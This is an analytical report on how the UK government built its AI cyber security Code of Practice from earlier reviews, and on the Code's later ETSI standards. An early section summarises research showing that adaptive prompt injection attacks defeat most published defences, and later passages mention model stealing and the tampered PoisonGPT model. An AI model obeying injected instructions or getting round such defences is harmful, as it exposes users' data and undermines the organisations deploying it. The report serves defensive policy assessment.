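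For *A study of cybersecurity literature on open-source software and AI*, Vasudevan, Piazza and colleagues (2026) screened 14,561 academic records at the University of Greenwich and found that only 43 met their criteria. The low proportion may partly reflect a broad search. They also reviewed 172 non-academic records, such as government guidance and standards, so there was again far more advice than research. The largest gaps included the "upstream governance" of open-source AI, roughly how projects manage a model before others build on it.

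Research on prompt injection has progressed furthest, and the results are mostly discouraging. Developers often test a defence on a fixed set of old attacks, but a real attacker whose first attempt fails will try something else. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) criticised this practice and called for tests against strong, adaptive attackers, including humans. Garraghan's bibliography includes a 2020 paper by Florian Tramèr and colleagues on adaptive attacks, but he doesn't discuss the problem.

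Attacks succeed much more often when they are adapted to the defence. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the most successful fixed attack on each defence worked 21.7% of the time on average, and the most successful adaptive attack worked 41.8% of the time. These figures are for one small language model. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) summarises two broader studies. In one, adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against all eight published defences tested. In the other, success rates exceeded 90% against a set of twelve defences.

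Newer models are still vulnerable. The most robust one in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries, but only 66% with the full query allowance. This is some support for query limits, though either rate would be too low for a bank. Training on more attacks does not always help. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reported on research in which it left AI agents easier to hijack. A large collection of attacks may contain the same one many times, so the number of successful attacks a security test finds is not a reliable measure of its quality.

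Defences outside the model look more promising. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) compared nine set-ups, and every one that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Ordinary software that checked the model's answers before the user saw them let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. The test suited filtering because the software could look for known secrets. It would be harder to write a filter for every piece of bad advice a bank's chatbot might give.

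In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, the NCSC's David C explains why prompt injection persists. Developers can reliably prevent SQL injection because a database can keep commands separate from data. A language model does not separate them, so prompt injection may never have a complete fix. He tells organisations to beware of products that claim to "stop" it. This qualifies Garraghan's view that many AI vulnerabilities are familiar, since a company that treats prompt injection as familiar could trust the wrong defence.

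Nevertheless, David C mainly recommends an old remedy, using ordinary software to restrict what the system can do. He repeats a rule that a model processing information from somebody should have only that person's privileges. Under this rule, the bank's chatbot could not make payments while reading a payment reference written by a stranger. Garraghan's entry on limiting model behaviour gives similar advice, but he found only two sources for it, compared with eleven for adversarial input detection. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) says that nobody yet knew whether controls on an agent's actions would withstand a strong attacker who adapted to them.

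## What did the government take from the reports?

The government based its plan mainly on guidelines the NCSC had already published. The Mindgard review supplied lists of supporting sources, and the risk assessment supplied arguments for covering every kind of AI at every stage of its life cycle. The government's summary of Garraghan's work omits his warning that hardly anyone had tested the defences.

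### The proposal of May 2024

In the Call for Views, DSIT proposed a voluntary Code of Practice with 12 principles, such as "Secure your supply chain" and "Monitor your system's behaviour". It planned to revise the Code after the consultation and submit it to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) as the basis for a global standard.

Each principle has numbered provisions, in which "shall" marks a requirement that an organisation must meet to follow the Code and "should" marks a recommendation. Under the draft, for example, the bank *shall* give its chatbot only the permissions it needs on other systems, and *should* log all the chatbot's inputs and outputs. The Code is voluntary, so ignoring even a requirement is not in itself illegal.

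The duties fall on three groups. Developers create AI systems, System Operators put them to use, and Data Controllers manage the data and who may use it. A bank that builds and runs its own chatbot is both a Developer and a System Operator. If it buys the chatbot, it is only a System Operator, and the supplier is the Developer. The bank's customers have no duties, and neither does a company that only sells other people's models.

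DSIT considered stronger measures but didn't adopt them. It wanted more evidence and more international agreement before regulating, and it thought industry should lead any certification scheme. It also dropped the idea of a form for developers to tell customers how they had secured a product, because of the burden and possible legal liability.

### A structure borrowed from the NCSC

The NCSC produced its 2023 guidelines with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and agencies from 18 countries endorsed them. At least seven of the draft Code's 12 principles have the same titles as sections of the guidelines. DSIT's footnotes link four more principles to sections with different titles.

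The Mindgard review's influence is hard to isolate because Garraghan cited the same guidelines for 11 of his 45 recommendations. For example, both he and DSIT advise organisations to check that a software library has controls against loading untrusted models. DSIT's footnote attributes this advice to the NCSC, so its inclusion in the Code may not be due to his review.

DSIT said only that the risk assessment and the literature review had "informed" the Code, and that it had matched publications to the principles to indicate "where there are crossovers".

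### Where the source lists came from

Most principles in the draft come with a list of publications. An annex to the Call for Views gives details of 19 of these publications and credits Mindgard with mapping them to the principles. For five principles, the list matches the one Garraghan gives for a single recommendation, except in abbreviation and order.

| Draft principle | Recommendation with the same sources | Number of sources |
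|---|---|---|
| 4. Ensure decisions on user interactions are informed by AI-specific risks | Query limits | 4 |
| 7. Secure your supply chain | Supply chain security | 4 |
| 8. Document your data, models and prompts | Documentation of data, models, code and prompts | 6 |
| 9. Conduct appropriate testing and evaluation | Red teaming | 7 |
| 12. Monitor your system's behaviour | Monitoring | 10 |

Five exact matches cannot be a coincidence, so somebody evidently reused Garraghan's lists. The lists for two other principles also seem to build on his. The threat modelling list combines his sources for red teaming and for a company plan. The secure design list includes all nine of his sources for access control, plus four more.

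Principle 10, on communication with users, has no sources. Principle 11, on security updates, has one, by the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator. Garraghan relies on that source alone for only one recommendation, virtualisation, which involves isolating an AI system from other systems. Principle 11's source list is therefore probably not another copied one.

The matches don't prove that DSIT took the provisions themselves from Garraghan, because Mindgard could have added the sources after DSIT wrote the text. The sources listed for a principle also don't support everything in it. Draft principle 4 covers prohibited uses and a system's known limitations as well as query limits, but its four sources are the ones Garraghan chose for query limits.

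Some of the sources are weak or hard to trace. The sources for secure design include OpenAI's web page introducing ChatGPT. Four principles cite "Nvidia 2023", which is not in the annex. In Garraghan's bibliography, that label refers to a software tool, but his matching entries cite an Nvidia article on AI security. The annex lists mostly guidance from governments and companies and omits the laboratory experiments he cited.

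DSIT took the overlap between recommendations from industry and governments as a sign that security requirements were essential, whereas Garraghan had noticed that the publications drew on one another. Ten of the 12 draft principles cite OWASP, so the Code's long lists of sources may make it seem to have more independent support than it does.

Still, DSIT did not require the least tested techniques, such as distillation, differential privacy and watermarking. Four of the five recommendations in the table concern management and working practices, where laboratory testing matters less.

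### From model stealing to rate limits

Query limits are the clearest example of a defence that went from the research into the Code. Grant Thornton and Manchester Metropolitan University listed model stealing as a vulnerability in the deployment phase that could lead to financial loss and the theft of proprietary technology. Garraghan listed query limits as a defence.

In draft provision 4.3, DSIT wrote that developers "should consider" limiting the rate of access to a model to prevent "attacks based on experimentation". This wording was weak even for a voluntary code, because a developer could comply by considering a limit and deciding against it.

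DSIT removed provision 4.3 from the final version, according to its *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025). It moved provision 4.6, which concerns attacks through an API (the connection by which other software uses a model), to principle 6, where it became 6.2. Under DSIT's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), a developer that offers an API to external customers or collaborators "shall apply controls" against such attacks, with rate limits given only as an example.

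The new provision is firmer because it requires the developer to act, but it is also narrower. A bank that builds its own chatbot and offers it only through its own app could argue that it doesn't offer customers an API. If the bank buys the chatbot, the duty falls on the supplier. The supplier might limit the bank's total traffic, which would do little to stop one customer from copying the model slowly.

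The provision on query limits has moved out of Principle 4, which is now about human responsibility for AI. But Principle 4 still lists the four sources that Garraghan gave for query limits.

A related recommendation became vaguer. Draft provision 8.2 advised developers not to include extra data in a model's outputs if it could help an attacker. This would have applied to the spam scores that researchers used to copy ProofPoint's email filter. Under the final Code, developers should instead evaluate whether outputs allow users to reverse engineer the model or its training data.

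### What the risk assessment contributed

DSIT reproduced the risk assessment's diagram of the AI lifecycle in the Call for Views. It also cited the report's finding of risks in every phase to argue against issuing guidance on one phase alone. That is a reasonable argument for a broad Code, though the report was designed to list vulnerabilities phase by phase and was almost certain to find some in each. The finding doesn't show that extra guidance on a single phase, such as maintenance, would be useless.

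DSIT also concluded from its research that different AI technologies face broadly similar threats, which would justify one Code for all. It attributed a version of this finding to the risk assessment. But Grant Thornton and Manchester Metropolitan University arranged the vulnerabilities by phase and did not systematically compare technologies such as language models and facial recognition. Their entry on prompt injection would not apply to most facial recognition systems.

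DSIT described the case studies more carefully than the report it was summarising. It gave the correct number, 22, and acknowledged that only a few were real incidents.

DSIT used the risk assessment again after the consultation. Of the 99 people and organisations that answered a question about further risks, 46% said they had some to raise. DSIT replied that the risk assessment already covered many of these and that others were outside the scope of the work.

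### Were organisations prepared?

The interviews for the risk assessment are weak evidence about British business. Grant Thornton and Manchester Metropolitan University invited 17 organisations and interviewed 7, including the two experts. Only one, a large bank, had deployed its own AI system, although others used standard products such as Microsoft's Copilot. All the organisations had at least 1,000 staff, so the interviews did not cover small companies.

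The bank assumed that its existing data loss prevention software would detect a serious leak from an AI system, but it had not tested this. It planned to write minimum security standards into its contracts so that it could take legal action after a breach. The healthcare insurer and the pension fund manager were talking to specialist start-ups but knew they could not judge how well the products worked, so they had turned to academics for help. One client, itself a cyber security specialist, was postponing advanced AI until better protection was available. None of the clients had a plan for responding to an attack on an AI system.

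The IFF survey covered 350 businesses, a much larger sample. According to DSIT, 47% had no cyber security practices specifically for AI and another 13% were unsure. Asked whether they expected AI companies to build particular security features into their products, 39% said no and 33% didn't know.

DSIT took these figures as evidence that businesses lacked knowledge. That is probably right for many of them, but the sample included businesses that were only considering AI and had nothing to protect yet. Among those without specific practices, 14% said they did not use AI for anything sensitive, which may be a good reason not to have them. The same share had not considered the matter or did not know enough about it. The survey covered seven sectors, and DSIT notes that it does not represent business as a whole.

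In the same survey, DSIT reports that 78% of these businesses had taken at least one step in the past year to identify cyber security risks. Some of these general precautions would have protected their AI as well.

### The consultation

DSIT received 123 responses, 68% of them from organisations. Several came from trade bodies that spoke for many members, and two from other parts of the UK government. Most of the individuals who responded worked in cyber security or IT, or were academics.

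Of the 116 who answered the main question, 80% supported a voluntary Code followed by a global standard, 11% opposed it and 9% didn't know. Support was closer to 76% of all respondents to the Call for Views, including those who skipped the question, although the final Code gives that figure as 80%. Support for the individual principles ranged from 83% for supply chain security to 90% for staff awareness.

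Some opponents thought a new standard was unnecessary, while others wanted the government to make the requirements compulsory immediately. DSIT answered the second group by citing the support for its own approach. This answer is incomplete because the question did not ask people to choose between voluntary and compulsory rules. Some respondents wanted compulsory rules later, which is compatible with starting from a voluntary Code.

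The most common complaint was that the Code lacked detail. Only 45% of respondents thought it gave organisations enough to improve their security, while 32% thought it did not and 23% didn't know. DSIT called the 45% "a majority" and cited it as a reason not to add more detailed provisions. It instead responded to the complaint by commissioning the technology company Kainos to write a guide to putting the Code into practice.

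A guide was a sensible response, since Garraghan had also found too little practical advice. However, DSIT's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* cites OWASP, MITRE and NIST, whose frameworks he had found to overlap. A guide based on such sources could explain a defence more clearly, but it could not show that the defence worked.

Cost was another concern. Of the 65 organisations that answered a question about it, 62% expected the Code to have financial or other effects on them, but very few gave figures. DSIT replied that a successful attack would cost more than good security, but did not estimate either cost. Respondents also worried about a shortage of people with the right skills, and DSIT pointed to its work on cyber security training and to a study of the services already on the market.

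### What changed in January 2025

DSIT published the final Code on 31 January 2025, under a new government. It renamed Data Controllers "Data Custodians", because the original term already had a meaning in data protection law. It also added "affected entities", which it confusingly defined as people and technologies "not directly affected" by AI systems or their decisions.

The Code gained a thirteenth principle, on the disposal of data and models. If the bank retires its chatbot, it now has to securely delete the relevant data and configuration details. Neither 2024 report covered disposal. The idea came from the consultation, and DSIT also wanted to match international definitions of the AI lifecycle. Lancaster University's later review lists disposal as a research gap, so the requirement was introduced before there was good evidence on how to meet it.

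Some provisions became stricter. Developers who share parts of a model now have to publish cryptographic hashes, short codes that let recipients check that nobody has altered the files. This would help against a tampered model such as PoisonGPT, which researchers at Mithril Security modified to give a false answer and uploaded to the model-sharing site Hugging Face. To detect the tampering, users would have to compare their copy with a hash from the original developer.

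DSIT loosened other provisions. The draft had recommended red teaming or similar tests, but respondents objected that the requirements were too prescriptive and that there was no agreed international framework for red teaming. The final Code recommends independent security testers without naming a method. DSIT also dropped a requirement to review staff training on AI security every six months.

The most questionable change was to provision 4.1. The draft had required "effective safeguards around model outputs through non-AI components and processes". For the bank, this could have meant ordinary software that blocks any reply containing another customer's account number. In the final version, developers and operators *should* instead make human oversight possible. Later experiments on prompt injection favoured the kind of safeguard that DSIT removed. DSIT could not have known those results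 in January 2025, but a filter can check every reply from a busy chatbot, which a person can't do.

A new provision, 2.2, has the opposite problem, because read literally it requires something that nobody knew how to do. It says Developers and System Operators "shall ensure" that AI systems are designed to withstand adversarial attacks, but Garraghan had quoted a NIST study that found no approach able to protect against all such attacks. DSIT seems to accept this elsewhere in the Code, where it warns that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems whatever controls an organisation applies.

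In the Code's introduction, DSIT names indirect prompt injection as a risk that distinguishes AI from other software, but no provision mentions prompt injection. The most useful protection against it is provision 2.6, which limits an AI system's permissions on other systems to those it needs. This was already a requirement (a "shall") in the draft. The Code was better on this point than the two 2024 reports behind it, which gave little attention to an AI system's permissions.

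### The ETSI standards

DSIT chose ETSI because industry has a large role there, its standards are free and it usually works quickly. In the Call for Views, DSIT had planned to submit the Code in September 2024, but it was still preparing to do so when it published the final version. In *AI cyber security* (2025), DSIT said it would work closely with the NCSC to develop the standard and an accompanying guide.

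ETSI published the standard as a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025, and the guide as a technical report, TR 104 128, in May. A European Standard based on the specification, EN 304 223, followed around the end of the year. Unlike a technical specification, which an ETSI committee can approve by itself, a European Standard is put to a vote of national standards bodies. DSIT had promised to update its own Code and guide to match ETSI's versions.

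DSIT said in May 2024 that it intended to monitor how many organisations adopted the Code and whether it worked, but it set no target in either version. Publishing a standard does not show that companies follow it. The growing number of British companies that sell AI security does not show this either, because a company can buy a security test without following the Code.

In January 2025 certification was still under discussion. DSIT was encouraging certification companies to contribute to the ETSI standard, and some respondents had asked for a scheme that would let organisations prove they followed the Code. The government had separately promised binding requirements for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models, but these would not have made the Code compulsory for a business such as a bank with a chatbot.
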